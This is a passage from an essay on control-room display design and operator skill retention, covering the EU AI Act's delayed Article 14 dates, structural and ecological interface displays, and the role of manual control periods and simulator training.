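Article 14 does not yet apply to high-risk systems. Its duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, which include AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). It is uncertain whether a program that only arranges an operator's screens would count as a safety component.

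### Objections to structural displays

The most practical objection is cost, because someone has to analyse the plant, and the plant may lack the sensors the graphics need. Kovesdi and colleagues note that American nuclear plants still rely largely on instruments from the 1970s and have tended to replace equipment piecemeal. A full redesign would be a large project for such a plant.

But a company doesn't have to adopt the whole method at once. The material balance missing at Texas City, for example, would have needed little more than a subtraction. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) take a similar view in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*. They acknowledge that attempts to use the method, including their own, have led to usability concerns and misconceptions. They aim to get past the "ecological" label and draw general lessons about displays that support "productive thinking".

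Designers already apply the method selectively. *Ecological interface design two decades on* (McIlroy and Stanton, 2015) reviewed applications of the method and found that 40% did not cite Rasmussen's three modes of control, although these are central to it. McIlroy and Stanton point out the method's flexibility and ask designers to report clearly how they have applied and adapted it. Clear reporting also matters to buyers, because a display with balance graphics may be called "ecological" even if no one has considered how it supports each of the three modes.

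Clutter is a more serious problem. In the refinery study, the functional overview helped less when many readings were changing, and Tharanathan and colleagues suggested that its shapes might then become visually overwhelming. A complicated plant still needs a display that shows the relations operators need, because they would otherwise have to work them out, but the display should not make every relation equally prominent.

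Training time seems a weaker objection, at least for detection. The refinery operators averaged ten years' experience on their current units and were more familiar with schematic displays, yet they noticed more with the new shapes after a short introduction. Learning to diagnose faults with balance graphics may take much longer.

Few plants have tried these displays, which makes the other objections harder to settle. Researchers who visited three refineries for *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations* found that none of the systems they reviewed helped operators make decisions, and that operators had to combine the data themselves. *Full Scale Evaluation of How Task-Based Overview Displays Impact Operator Workload* attributes the absence of newer technologies from American nuclear control rooms to a lack of evidence, but the best evidence would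 come from plants that had installed them. Nuclear Engineering International reports, however, that oil and gas companies have used a related style of large display, Information Rich Design, which was developed in Norway to show how a process changes.

### Simulators and periods of manual control

A company can also maintain operators' knowledge without changing the display. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She wrote that if this idea was "laughable", the company had to provide simulator practice. She also knew of one automated plant where operators would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

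Fifteen minutes of manual control a shift adds up to 45 hours over 180 shifts. It shows operators how the real plant responds to their actions, which monitoring rarely does. But the plant is working normally for nearly all of those hours, so they get little practice with faults. Manual control is also unsuitable for processes that move too fast or cost too much when they go wrong.

Practice at the controls may not preserve the knowledge that operators most need. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display or recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these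 tasks.

This result partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected manual skills to fade as well. It supports her larger worry, because the pilots had relied on the map display for some of the thinking they found hard without it. However, the study tested only 16 pilots and had no earlier test of the same people, so it cannot show how much skill any of them had lost.

A simulator lets operators practise handling faults that they do not meet in normal running. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators needed an accurate one to practise fast reactions. Static pictures of a control panel are enough only for faults that the operator can recognise once the readings have settled. An instructor cannot simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, but can choose one that is new to the trainee and see how the trainee investigates it.

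How operators are trained matters as much as the equipment they use. In 1977, Andrew Shepherd and colleagues compared ways of teaching people to diagnose faults from a chemical plant's control panel. People who had learned diagnostic rules did better on unfamiliar faults than those who had learned only the theory of the plant.

Unlike both kinds of practice, structural displays are available on every shift and need no extra sessions, but an operator can use them without thinking. A supervisor could combine the approaches by asking an operator to predict how the level and the balance graphic will respond to a manual change, then make the change and compare the result with the prediction. This takes a few minutes, and a wrong prediction reveals a gap in the operator's knowledge while the plant is still running normally.
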